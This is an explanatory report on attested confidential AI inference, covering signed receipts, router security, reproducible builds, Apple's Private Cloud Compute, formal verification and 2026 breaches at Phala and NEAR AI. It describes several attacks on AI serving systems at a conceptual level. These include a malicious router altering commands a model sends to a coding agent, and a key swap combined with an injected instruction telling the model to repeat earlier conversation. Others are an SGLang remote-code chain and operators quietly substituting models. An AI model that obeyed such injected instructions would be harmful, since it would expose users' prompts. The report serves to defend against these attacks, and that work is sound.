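A secure connection provides evidence only to the two parties at its ends, so a user who later wants to show an auditor which system produced an answer needs a record the auditor can check. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, proposes a format for such a record. The software in the TEE signs one receipt for each request it processes.

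| Part of the receipt | What it identifies | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The model's files | That the software loaded or ran them |
| Request and response hashes | The exact data received and returned | That the model produced this response from this request |
| Hash of the attestation document | The platform evidence to check | That the machine made the evidence at the time of the request |
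| CPU measurements | The software in the TEE | Anything about the accelerator |
| Nonce (optional) | The requester's own challenge | Freshness, if the requester did not choose it |
| Sequence number | The receipt's place in a session | That the count is honest, since compromised software can sign any number |

An auditor first checks the receipt's signature and hashes. The auditor, or a verifier working for them, then has to obtain the platform's evidence, check it, and confirm that it covers the signing key. If both checks pass, a user who received a reply demanding ether could prove that attested software signed the receipt for it. The receipt would not show whether the model wrote the reply or other software in the TEE substituted it.

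The evidence usually dates from when the software started, so someone who needs newer evidence has to ask for a fresh attestation in addition to the receipt.

The receipt also cannot include accelerator evidence. A service running on H100 GPUs can issue receipts, but they cover only the CPU side, and the draft forbids presenting them as proof that the GPU was in confidential mode. The auditor has to check the GPU separately, and Tsyrulnikov leaves a combined format to a future version. The draft supports only Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so a service on AMD's SEV-SNP, such as Meta's, cannot issue a conforming receipt.

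### Gateways and resellers

Many users reach a model through another company's gateway, also called an API router, which gives them access to several model providers through one account. The user's encrypted connection normally ends at the router, which opens another one to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious router can copy passwords from prompts, change a command that a model sends to a coding agent, or replace a software package with a malicious one that has a similar name. The router can escape an auditor's tests by attacking only chosen requests.

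Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router whose data path runs in a TEE. A small program on the user's computer checks the router's evidence before it sends the prompt. The code in the TEE forwards data unchanged to destinations fixed in its measured image, while billing and the choice of account stay on the ordinary host. In tests, AEGIS stopped all the attacks, every one of which worked on a plain router. The protected path has 851 lines of code and adds about 6 milliseconds to a request. The host can still see the length and timing of messages.

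AEGIS assumes that the model provider is honest and requires no attestation from it. This makes AEGIS practical with existing services, but the evidence covers only the router. The user learns that the prompt reached the right provider unread and unaltered, but nothing about the provider's inference stack.

Another approach is to encrypt the prompt all the way to a protected machine at the provider, so that the gateway relaying it cannot read it. Venice, which resells access to models, offers this. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a weakness in it that a researcher known as KTibow reported in November 2026.

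The protected machine has to encrypt its answer so that the user can decrypt it. In Venice's format, the user's software sends the key for this in a header outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites that header every time. An insider, or an intruder on that server, could insert a different key and read the answer. KTibow wrote that Venice or Phala, a company that runs protected machines, could also add an instruction to repeat the earlier conversation, which would expose the prompts too. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

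The report describes a possible attack, and Miller cites no case of its use against customers. The weakness is still serious in a service that promises end-to-end encryption, because the protected machine's evidence would remain valid during the attack. A signed receipt would not reveal the attack either. The attacker could read the answer, re-encrypt it with the user's real key and deliver it unchanged, so the response hash would match. Putting the response key inside the encrypted request would prevent the key swap, because the gateway could not read the key and could replace it only by discarding the user's prompt.

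## How can an outsider know that the measured software is good?

A user who has checked the evidence and its binding knows which machine answered and can compare its measurements with reference values. But a match does not show that the program behaves well. Imamura (2026) describes a further problem in *Attestable Audit*. If only the developer of proprietary software can compute the reference value, the user can confirm that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" but must trust the developer for the rest.

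To rely on more than the developer's word, the user needs someone else to examine the code and needs to know that the machine runs that same code.

### From source code to a reference value

A provider of open software can make that connection in five steps:

1. It publishes the source code.
2. It makes the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same files, bit for bit.
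3. It publishes the measurement of those files as the reference value.
4. It enters every release in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. It gives users client software that refuses to send a prompt to any machine whose measurements are not in the log.

Most software does not build reproducibly by default. Build tools often store the build time or a folder name in their output, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them. If the digests of two builds differ, a checker cannot tell from the digests alone whether a timestamp or a backdoor is the cause. Developers solve this by using fixed versions of every tool and library and removing anything that varies between builds. According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), anyone checking a build needs the full set of build tools, a deterministic environment and about as much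 computing power as the original build used.

A provider can instead publish only the finished program. Outsiders can still hash it to get the reference value and study it with tools that analyse machine code. Studying machine code is slower than reading source code, and a subtle flaw is easier to miss.

The public log, called a transparency log, usually stores its entries in a Merkle tree, like the one that Spoczynski and Melara use for model weights. With four releases, the root is:

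R4 = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )

To prove that release 3 is in the log, the log's operator sends h4 and H(h1 || h2), and the client recomputes R4. A log of a million releases needs a proof of only about 20 hashes. When four more releases arrive, the root becomes:

R8 = H( R4 || H( H(h5 || h6) || H(h7 || h8) ) )

Anyone who kept R4 needs only one more hash to check that R8 extends it. If the operator had changed or removed a release covered by R4, combining R4 with that hash would not produce R8.

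A log cannot stop a provider from releasing bad software, but it does stop the provider from secretly giving one person an altered version, because that person's client would reject a release that is not in the log. The log's operator could still show that person a false copy, so independent parties have to compare the roots that different users receive.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. PCC follows the five steps closely, except that Apple publishes compiled programs and only part of the source code.

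Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a load balancer that offers a device a small set of servers, called nodes, to handle its request. The device checks each node's certificate and compares the node's attested measurements with the public log. It then encrypts the request's key only for the nodes that pass. The load balancer and other supporting machines never hold a key that could decrypt the request.

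Apple also designed the nodes so that the measurements cover all the code they run. Each program must be on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nothing can add to the list while the node runs. Programs on the node cannot generate new code either. So an unmeasured plug-in, like D in the toy example of measured boot, could not start.

Apple left out some software that a reviewer would otherwise have to worry about. Nodes have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, so only predefined logs and metrics can leave them. Each node encrypts its data volume with a random key that it discards at every restart, so anything left on the volume becomes unreadable.

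An attacker who controls one node might try to steer a particular person's requests to it. To prevent this, Apple routes requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, and authorises them with single-use credentials that do not identify the user. An attacker would therefore have to compromise many nodes to have a good chance of capturing one person's data, and a broad attack is easier to detect.

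Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools the company gives outsiders. Anyone with a suitable Mac can check the log's consistency, download a release, run it in a virtual machine and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple has published source code for several important components, including those that create and check attestations, under a limited-use licence. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with full privileges on a node, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

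The design still leaves users dependent on Apple. Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a related software update comes out first. A device may therefore trust a release for weeks before outsiders can examine it. The log would preserve evidence of a bad release, but users would already have sent it data by the time outsiders found the problem. Apple also writes the device software that performs the check. An outside auditor has examined some of Apple's controls, but Apple says the examination covered the system for provisioning nodes, which is separate from the quality of the inference software.

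PCC was easier to build because Apple designs its own chips, operating system, inference software and client devices. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* a version that runs in Google's data centres on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple treats everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base, including the host software that TDX is supposed to remove the need to trust. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a single forged signature is not enough to fake it.

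Apple wrote that it would phase in this version's full protections over the summer of 2026, and it promised to publish all the binaries. Those binaries may help outsiders least with the GPUs, because outsiders know so little about what NVIDIA's firmware is supposed to do.

### Why other inference stacks are harder to publish

Inference engines change quickly. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each change would need 97 hours, nearly two and a half working weeks, to get through that one release. The engine is also only part of an image, which includes Python packages, CUDA libraries and an operating system and can take up many gigabytes. Providers often have to install security fixes before anyone could finish a review.

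Neither reviewers nor the provider can see the source of NVIDIA's closed software and firmware, so a provider that opens all its own code still can't offer a complete reproducible build. The provider can include NVIDIA's files unchanged and publish their digests, but this lets outsiders confirm only that the files are NVIDIA's.

Providers may also want to keep their serving code secret, because faster kernels and better scheduling reduce the cost of every answer. Cohere started offering confidential inference in September 2026 without publishing its code. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the company plans to open-source the full serving stack so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. Cohere has registered its reference values with Intel's attestation service. Until it publishes the code, a match with those values shows that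 a machine runs software Cohere approved, but outsiders cannot examine that software.

Even when the code is open, the measurement may not cover the program that runs. Juraj Bednar, who wrote a tool for encrypting prompts to the reseller Venice, examined the attested gateway that receives them. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) reports that the gateway, which Phala operates, builds its code at startup and uses a cache that survives restarts, rather than running a pinned binary (a finished program with a fixed, measured digest).

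The evidence can cover the build instructions, but the resulting program also depends on what is in the cache. Anyone able to change the cache might change the program without changing the measurements. Bednar does not report that anyone did this. A known solution is to build the program in advance and measure the result.

Bednar found other gaps in the same chain. The operator may be able to insert a key that gives it root access to the enclave, and the attestation does not show whether it has. The measured settings allow public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose parts of failed requests. The gateway records whether the next machine passed attestation, but on Venice's route it does not block the request if the check fails. The measured claims do not cover the serving software or the model's weights. Bednar still considers the service better than an ordinary promise not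 to log prompts. That is reasonable, since the user can at least find out what the service's guarantees do not cover.

### Building and auditing closed code inside a TEE

If outsiders cannot repeat a build, they may be able to get evidence from the machine that performed it. In an attestable build, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025, the compiler runs inside an attested environment. The environment signs a statement giving the digests of the source code and of the program compiled from it. Imamura writes that Hugenroth and colleagues mainly used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These depend on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation, so anyone relying on a build made in one also has to trust Amazon.

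The build needs supervision because it runs scripts from the source code and from every library the software uses. *Kettle* (2026) describes an earlier design that treats the build as untrusted. A protected program first records the digest of the source code, then runs the build inside a sandbox and records the digest of the result. A malicious build script therefore cannot alter the record of which source code went in.

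| Method | What an outsider does | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Repeats the build and compares the digests | The compiler and other build tools |
| Attestable build | Checks a signed statement from the machine that ran the build | The build tools, the software that supervises them and the TEE |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | Checks a mathematical proof that a certain compiler turned this source into this program | The compiler and the proof system |

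The confidential services of Phala and NEAR AI are built on dstack, which already uses attestable builds for two of its own components. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to dstack, calls reproducible builds the "gold standard" but says they are often too complex for real-world use.

Users also need a way to check the software that performs an attestable build. If its measurement comes only from the developer, they are no better off. *Kettle* solves this by making its own releases and virtual machine image reproducible. Outsiders then have to rebuild only one fairly stable tool, and can use its signed statements for many programs that are harder to rebuild.

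Outsiders can't tell from an attestable build of closed source code whether the code is good. In October 2026, Imamura, of the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposed that the developer run automated audits of the secret code inside a TEE, which signs the results. These audits might include security scans, tests with random inputs, AI reviews or checks of formal proofs.

As a simplified example of how the parts connect, suppose the source code has the digest 31, the build settings have the digest 14, and the finished program has the measurement 86.

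- The builder's certificate contains 31, 14 and 86.
- The auditor's certificate contains 31, 14, the audit's settings and its verdict.
- The machine that serves users attests that it runs a program with the measurement 86.

The user's verifier checks the signatures, then traces 86 back to 31 and 14, and from there to the verdict. Suppose a dishonest developer passes the audit with clean code but builds the real service from different code, whose digest is 45. The builder's certificate then contains 45, which does not match the 31 in the auditor's certificate, and the user learns of the mismatch without seeing the code.

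Imamura built a prototype of the audit half. It runs Bandit, a scanner that looks for insecure patterns in Python code, inside an Intel SGX enclave, and ties the scanner's report to the digest of a Python script. A Python script is a much simpler case than an inference engine with compiled kernels. Bandit would also be a weak check on privacy, because an engine could save every prompt to an ordinary file without containing any pattern that Bandit considers insecure.

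The scheme does not assess the quality of the audit tools, and it lets each user decide how much to trust a verdict. A developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that users specify in advance which audits and settings they require. Users still have to trust the TEE and the build tools. A compiler with a hidden backdoor could add malicious code to a program whose source passes every audit, and all the certificates would still be valid.

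### Mathematical proofs about inference software

Formal verification can show that certain problems cannot occur, not just that scanners and tests found none. Developers write a precise specification of what the program must or must not do. They then construct a proof that every possible run of the program satisfies it, and a computer checks the proof. The proof holds for the runs that its mathematical model of the program and machine covers.

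*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, December 2026) presents two systems that apply formal verification to attested inference. ZDR stands for zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to keep customers' data. Attestation identifies the program and links it to an encryption key, and the proof covers how the program handles data.

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A service designed for verification, running the model Qwen3-0.6B | The executable compiled from llama2.c, an existing C program, without modification |
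| What the proof covers about privacy | A successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the encrypted channel of the client that asked | The program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |
| What it covers about the answer | The inference is correct | Nothing |
| Model | The approved one | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B format |

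Verity's privacy property is stricter than ordinary memory safety, which only prevents a program from accessing memory it should not. The engine stores intermediate results in a cache while a model generates text. Suppose Alice asks about her medical records and Bob's request then reuses the same area of memory. A faulty engine might read Alice's old entries while it computes Bob's answer, even though every memory access is valid. Verity's proof rules this out by showing that Bob's answer depends only on his request and the model. Verity also has proofs about how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

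Bastion's property is narrower but easier to apply to existing software. A program that can write only to one pipe cannot log prompts to a disk, whatever the weights make it compute. Other software has to read from that pipe and deliver the answer, and Bastion's proof does not cover that software. The property is about files and output, so it also does not guarantee that the answer is right or that its length and timing reveal nothing.

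Both systems need a TEE that keeps memory private and correctly reports which program is running. The client also has to compare the evidence with its own list of approved software before it sends anything. If an attacker can read the TEE's memory or forge its evidence, the proof still holds for the program but no longer protects the user. Someone also has to read the specification, since a proof that a program writes no files is of little use if the program can send prompts over the network. Reading the specification is still much less work than reading the whole program.

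These systems are far smaller than a production service. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters, and llama2.c is a compact program for running one family of models. A production engine batches the requests of many users, shares cached results between them and spreads its work over several GPUs. Each of these features adds a way for one user's data to affect another's answer. Developers also have to keep the proofs up to date, and a release with 584 changes could invalidate many of them.

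The accelerator's kernels need separate proofs. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) describes a system for verifying kernels in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate code. The researchers proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct (56 percent) and found 38 bugs. The bugs are a good reason to do this work, but a proof about PTX does not cover the driver's translation of PTX into the chip's own instructions, and the translator is closed-source.

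Formal proofs could also make attestable audits more useful. In Imamura's design, the developer can give the auditor a secret proof along with the secret code, and publish only the specification. The certificate would then show that the code satisfies the specification, which is a much stronger result than a clean scanner report. Nobody has yet combined formal proofs with attestable audits for an inference engine.

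### Who reads the published code?

Publishing code lets people examine it but doesn't ensure that anyone does. In November 2026, Miller looked at who had examined the software of the smaller private inference providers, such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. The only professional audit was of dstack, which the company zkSecurity audited in 2025. No provider Miller knew of offered rewards for finding flaws in this software.

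Volunteers do most of the remaining work. They usually start by downloading a service's attestation evidence, then look for anything the host can change, or any data it can reach, without visibly affecting that evidence. Bednar's finding about the cache came from this kind of examination. Some checks are automated. Bednar describes a public dashboard, run by Miller, that tests about twenty providers every day and compares what their evidence proves with what they advertise.

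The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, shows what such reviewers can find and what they can miss. It has published a review of every NEAR AI software image since July 2026, dozens in all. In August it noted that the administrative routes of SGLang, the inference engine, required no password. In September it added that only NEAR AI's own proxy stood between those routes and requests from outside. Attackers broke in by that path in November. The company later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door", but according to Miller, it had missed that one of the routes could run code and that a flaw in the proxy let outside requests through.

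The reviewers had identified a missing defence but not the combination that made it dangerous. Finding such combinations takes longer than checking each image for changes, and a company that reviews dozens of images in a few months has little time for each. A warning in a published review protects users only if the provider acts on it or client software rejects the release.

Having several reviewers may not help if they all look in the same places. Of the four reviews that missed the flaw in Venice's encryption, Miller wrote one and Bednar two. Both are experienced with these systems, and Bednar found serious weaknesses elsewhere in the same service. The attestation evidence would not have drawn their attention to the header that contained the flaw.

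Professional reviewers with more time would probably find more, as Trail of Bits did in its audit of WhatsApp's service. But Meta has changed the software since then, so a user who wants to rely on a review needs to know which release it examined. A transparency log can help show whether the machine answering the user still runs that release.

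## What has gone wrong in services that were attested?

In November 2026, two companies that sell attested inference, Phala and NEAR AI, had intruders who could read customers' requests. Phala's breached server was running with its protection bypassed. NEAR AI's protection was on, but the intruder took over the inference engine inside it. Neither intruder had to break the hardware. An audit of six TEE-based services found another kind of failure, in which verification passes without checking something the user cares about.

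### Two million planted secrets

An experiment that did not involve attestation seems to have revealed the Phala breach. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), chief research officer of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes seeding two million AI prompts with canary tokens, which are secrets planted to reveal theft when someone uses them. The tokens were unique web links and login credentials, and Dragos sent them out between July and November, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Each token appeared in only one place, so anyone who used it must have read the prompt that carried it.

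Intruders had been stealing data from three inference providers for months, in one case since mid-July. None of the companies knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the thief took a couple of hundred keys to Amazon's cloud, each of which Dragos had sent in exactly one request. The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it first arrived rather than at the inference engine. Attesting only the engine would not have helped, because the prompts were readable before they reached it.

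The number of planted keys matters because a thief may not use every key they steal. If a thief tries a random 2 percent of the stolen keys, a single planted key has a 2 percent chance of revealing the theft, while 200 have a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. A thief who reads prompts but never uses the secrets in them would trigger nothing, so although the experiment is strong evidence against the providers where planted keys were used, it is only weak evidence in favour of the others.

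Some leaks happened without an intruder. Sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which would not change the hash of the weights. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models. It did so even for roughly two in three of the requests whose settings forbade collecting or keeping the data. The same scraper also opened links from prompts that Dragos sent to US companies hosting the lab's models.

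OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped the three breached companies in response. It also removed 125 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) from its list for zero data retention. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

Zero data retention is normally a contractual promise that customers have little way to check. Kang lists other failures from the same period. The software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a zero-retention contract, and the AI company MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and opened them later. Attested inference is supposed to replace such promises with public code that users can check against the software running on the machine. Yet one of the three companies OpenRouter dropped sells only attested inference.

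Miller says the three companies are apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and points out that TEE providers are overrepresented among them. TEE providers together carry at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day, though counting providers would be a fairer comparison than counting tokens. Three companies are too few to show that TEE providers are less secure than others, but the sample doesn't support the claim that they are more secure either.

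### Protection that was switched off

A machine that keeps its operator out is hard to debug, so developers of confidential computing software often keep a development mode that skips some checks or leaves a login open. They are supposed to turn it off before customers use the service.

According to Miller, Phala's breached server was running in "a developer bypass mode". The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Kang says the attacker could then read inference requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed.

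Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped this attack. The argument holds for the dashboard. A TEE is designed to protect data even if everything outside it is hostile, so an intruder in the operator's monitoring system should see only encrypted requests. The breach could expose prompts because the bypass had removed the main safeguard against a hostile environment.

Months earlier, Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of providers, had also placed Phala's own models in its lowest category, Stage 0. On 5 May 2026, all of those models started from a development image, and a startup script gave the operator remote access to the machine.

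The startup script was part of the measured configuration, so the evidence accurately described a machine that its operator could log in to. A verifier that checked only for genuine hardware would have accepted the machine, as would one that compared the measurements with Phala's own reference values, if those came from the same development image. Only a policy against development images would have rejected it, and since every model used one, that policy would have ruled out every Phala machine. The review's finding concerns operator access and the November breach involved a bypass mode, so the finding does not by itself explain the breach. In both cases, production machines were running with settings meant for development.

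Most of Phala's users also could not easily check its evidence themselves, because they reached Phala through OpenRouter. OpenRouter sent Phala most of its traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November and nothing afterwards. Like other gateways, OpenRouter would have had to check Phala's evidence for its users.

### A flaw inside the protected area

NEAR AI runs the inference engine SGLang inside confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, describes an intruder who exploited SGLang to run code on one inference server and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. Miller reconstructs how the intruder got in:

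1. NEAR AI's proxy stands between the internet and the engine and should pass on only ordinary requests. A flaw let an outside request through to SGLang's control routes, which administrators use to manage the running engine.
2. SGLang can demand an administrator's password on these routes, but NEAR AI's configuration had never set one.
3. One route, meant for updating the model's weights, could turn the data it received into running code.

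Each weakness would have been much less dangerous on its own, because a sound proxy would have kept outsiders away from the open route, and a password would have stopped a request that slipped past the proxy. There was also reason to be cautious with SGLang, because researchers had reported flaws in it that could let attackers run code remotely (SC Media, *Significant security flaws flagged in LangSmith, SGLang*).

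The engine has to read prompts to answer them, so code running with its privileges can read them too. NEAR AI says that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November. NEAR AI does not say that the intruder read any confidential request, and reading memory does not always leave a trace.

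NEAR AI did confirm other losses. The intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users from a system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already retired. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment that ran outside the TEE. The company revoked two customers' access keys that had appeared in logs.

A TEE protects the software inside it from the host but does not confine that software. Here the intruder started within the protected server and moved outwards into systems with weaker protection. To prevent that, the operator has to limit which systems a confidential VM can contact and what credentials it holds, as it would for any other server exposed to the internet.

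### What attestation showed during the intrusion

Neither NEAR AI nor Miller reports a failed attestation check, and there is no reason to expect that one would have failed. The hardware measured the VM when it started, and the intruder's code arrived later through a running program, so it went unmeasured, like component D in the toy example of measured boot.

A more independent verifier would not have detected the intruder either. In August, NEAR AI (2026) announced that it had added Intel's attestation service, complaining that in most deployments "the operator attests, the operator verifies" and customers have to accept the result. The change addressed that conflict of interest, but Intel's service appraises the same measurements as NEAR AI's own verifier, so it had no more information about the intruder.

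The missing password, by contrast, was visible in advance. The evidence correctly identified an approved but unsafe configuration, and anyone could look that configuration up, because NEAR AI publishes its deployment configurations and records the digest of each one on a public blockchain. The volunteer reviewers at teemoon did so in August and saw that the control routes were open.

*Is private inference real yet?* had rated NEAR AI a stage above Phala in the spring. The rating assumed a client that rejects any changed configuration until someone has reviewed the change. Such a client is much stricter than the ones most people use, and it protects well against an operator who quietly swaps the software. It could not protect against a configuration that was already unsafe before the review, unless the reviewer recognised the danger.

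Attestation was more useful after the attack. NEAR AI said it had installed a fix on all its inference servers. If the fix changed the measured image or configuration, as one would expect, customers can check which servers run the new version and refuse to use any that still run the old one.

Customers need to know which software versions are safe. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted on 10 November that NEAR AI had not named the affected versions of SGLang, given the flaw an identifier or said whether the SGLang project had released a fix. This missing information matters to every other company that runs SGLang.

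NEAR AI told users who had not heard from it that they did not need to do anything, but it did not say whether it had contacted those whose requests passed through the affected server. Brave, the browser maker, runs its assistant Leo's chats with the model GLM 5.3 Flash on NEAR AI's protected machines. NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of these chats. One configuration that Miller cites as evidence of the missing password is for GLM 5.3 Flash, but that does not establish which server the intruder entered.

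### A change that the measurements could have revealed

An earlier incident at Phala had a different cause and is better documented. Phala rents out confidential VMs, which customers manage through an online interface. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in that interface on 31 May and 1 June to change other customers' VMs.

The attacker added a malicious script that ran before the customer's own software. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the script may have read decrypted environment variables, which customers often use to give a program its passwords and keys. Phala undid the changes, banned the accounts involved and advised affected customers to replace the VMs and the secrets.

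Phala's system measures this kind of script along with the rest of the configuration, so a customer who requested new evidence and compared it with the expected value should have seen a mismatch. Yet the altered VMs could apparently still decrypt the customers' variables. This suggests that the system released these secrets without requiring the customer to approve the exact configuration that received them. If it had required that approval, the attacker could still have broken the VMs by changing them, but the new script could not have obtained the secrets.

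### Checks that pass without testing what matters

The two Phala incidents and the NEAR AI intrusion involved attackers. Kang's research group looked for weaknesses that a service's own operator could exploit, or that could arise by accident. In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, the group audited six TEE-based systems for AI inference and identified nine recurring classes of failure. In three of these, verification could pass even though:

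- the service ran a different model from the one the user had approved;
- nobody had checked the generation settings;
- no evidence showed that the CPU and the GPU had taken part in the same inference.

Attestation can miss a model mismatch. Suppose a service advertises a model with 70 billion weights. Its measured image contains the operating system and the inference engine, but the engine reads the model's name from a file outside the image. The operator edits that file so the engine loads a model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the new model takes up 16 gigabytes instead of 140, so it is much cheaper to run.

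The user's verifier then checks the processor's signature, the GPU's signature, the nonce and the engine's measurements, and finds them all correct. The approved engine is running on genuine hardware, but it has loaded the wrong model. Publishing the digest of the 70-billion-weight model would help only if measured software compared that digest with the files it loads.

Unchecked settings can do similar damage even when the weights and the engine are the approved ones. In the earlier example, a patient with chest pain who asked for a temperature of 0.5 and received 2 would get an answer starting with "Rest" about three times as often. Because nothing ties the CPU's evidence to the GPU's, a service can also pass attestation with CPU evidence from one machine and GPU evidence from another.

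These failures lie in the verifier or in the choice of what to measure, and the evidence may be entirely accurate. Kang's group also develops formally verified inference as a remedy, so Kang has an interest in the conclusion. But the reasoning does not depend on that remedy, because a user can test for each failure by asking which signed value would change if the operator changed the model or the settings.

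*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (November 2026) describes a design that closes several of these gaps at startup. The attested configuration fixes the digests of the container images, the commands that start them and the storage they can use. The container image also contains the expected digests of the model's weights, tokenizer and configuration, and a loader checks the downloaded files against these digests before the inference engine vLLM can read the files. vLLM starts only if another program confirms that the GPU is in its production confidential mode and has valid evidence.

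With this design, the operator in the example could not substitute the smaller model without changing the measured image or stopping the service. Users have to trust the measured program to check the GPU's evidence for them. Settings that arrive with each request would need a separate check. The design would not have stopped an attack like the one on NEAR AI, because a flaw in vLLM could still let an intruder run code after every startup check had passed.

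### "The hardware worked as designed"

Providers and researchers who favour attested inference have two replies to these incidents. The first is that the hardware worked as designed. NEAR AI writes that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Miller says of Phala that "a TEE only helps if it's used". Both are correct, and neither incident suggests that the attackers broke Intel's or NVIDIA's protection.

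The replies are less convincing when compared with what the companies had told their customers. NEAR AI said in its launch announcement, carried by Business Wire, that its proofs gave users "total confidence that their data was processed securely and privately". It later described a sealed environment "inaccessible even to NEAR AI or the hardware owner" in a product announcement. A specialist would read the second statement as a claim about the operator and the host, which the intrusion does not disprove. Most users would take the two statements together to mean that nobody else could read their prompts, which was untrue on 8 November for anyone whose request reached the compromised server.

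The gap was wider at Phala. A press release on Zawya about its partnership with OLLM said that every workload runs encrypted inside a confidential computing chip and that data "remains protected from input to output". This was wrong for a server in bypass mode, even as a specialist would read it. Phala's *Private Inference* offers customers a gateway attestation report, a signed receipt for each request and a reference to the attested session with the machine that served the model. These could help customers detect a bypassed server, but only if their software checks them and rejects servers in development mode.

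The second reply is that public evidence made outside review possible. NEAR AI stresses that its code and configurations remain public so that anyone can verify what is running. This is an advantage over AtlasCloud and GMICloud, whose customers had no comparable evidence to study. Reviewers found development images at Phala six months before the November breach, and open control routes at NEAR AI three months before the intrusion. But both services kept running after these findings, and customers kept sending them prompts.

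How far public evidence could have helped depends on the failure:

| Failure | What outsiders could see beforehand | What could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Phala's bypass mode | Similar problems, which Phillips had reported | Clients and gateways that reject development modes |
| NEAR AI's missing password | The gap in the published configuration | Setting the password |
| NEAR AI's faulty proxy and unsafe control route | Only what a close study of the code would reveal | A deeper audit, or a formal proof that outside requests cannot reach the control routes |
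| Altered scripts on Phala's rented VMs | Nothing before the attack, but a changed measurement during it | Releasing secrets only to configurations that the customer has approved |
| A substituted model | That the measured files do not fix the model's digest | Measured software that checks the model before loading it |

Strict clients could have protected their users by acting on more of these warnings. A client that acted on the spring review would have refused every model Phala served itself. One that rejected servers with open control routes would have refused the affected NEAR AI servers from August until the company closed those routes. In either case, though, users would have had to find another attested provider, send their prompts without that protection, or wait.

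## Can software be measured while it runs?

A measurement describes code at the moment it was hashed. The machine then runs that code, sometimes for weeks, and the code can change in the meantime. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. At NEAR AI, the intruder's code arrived after the hardware had measured the VM, so the measurement did not cover it.

Load-time measurement covers a program's bytes as the machine copies them from disk into memory. The processor then runs the copy in memory. An attacker who overwrites part of that copy changes neither the file on disk nor the measurement register, which changes only when software extends it. Requesting evidence more often does not help, because each new signature covers the same measurements.

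To close the gap, something has to examine the software again after it starts. The methods below are in order of depth.

| Method | What it measures | Who measures it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File measurement | Files as the machine opens or runs them | The operating-system kernel | Changes in memory |
| Kernel-memory checks | The operating-system kernel's tables, modules and data structures | A checker inside that kernel or at a more privileged level | Hooks it does not look for, and most attacks on applications |
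| Process-memory checks | A running program's code | The operating-system kernel or a privileged program | Altered data, and misuse of approved code |
| Control-flow attestation | The path a program takes through its code | An isolated measurement engine | Altered data that leaves the path unchanged |

### Files and memory

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) dates from 2004, according to *PDRIMA* (2025). When the machine runs or opens a file that IMA's policy covers, the kernel hashes the file and adds the digest to a list. It also extends a TPM register, which the TPM can sign for a remote verifier, as *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) explains. The verifier replays the list as it would a boot log. IMA would therefore record a plug-in file that an engine loads an hour after starting, if the policy covers that file.

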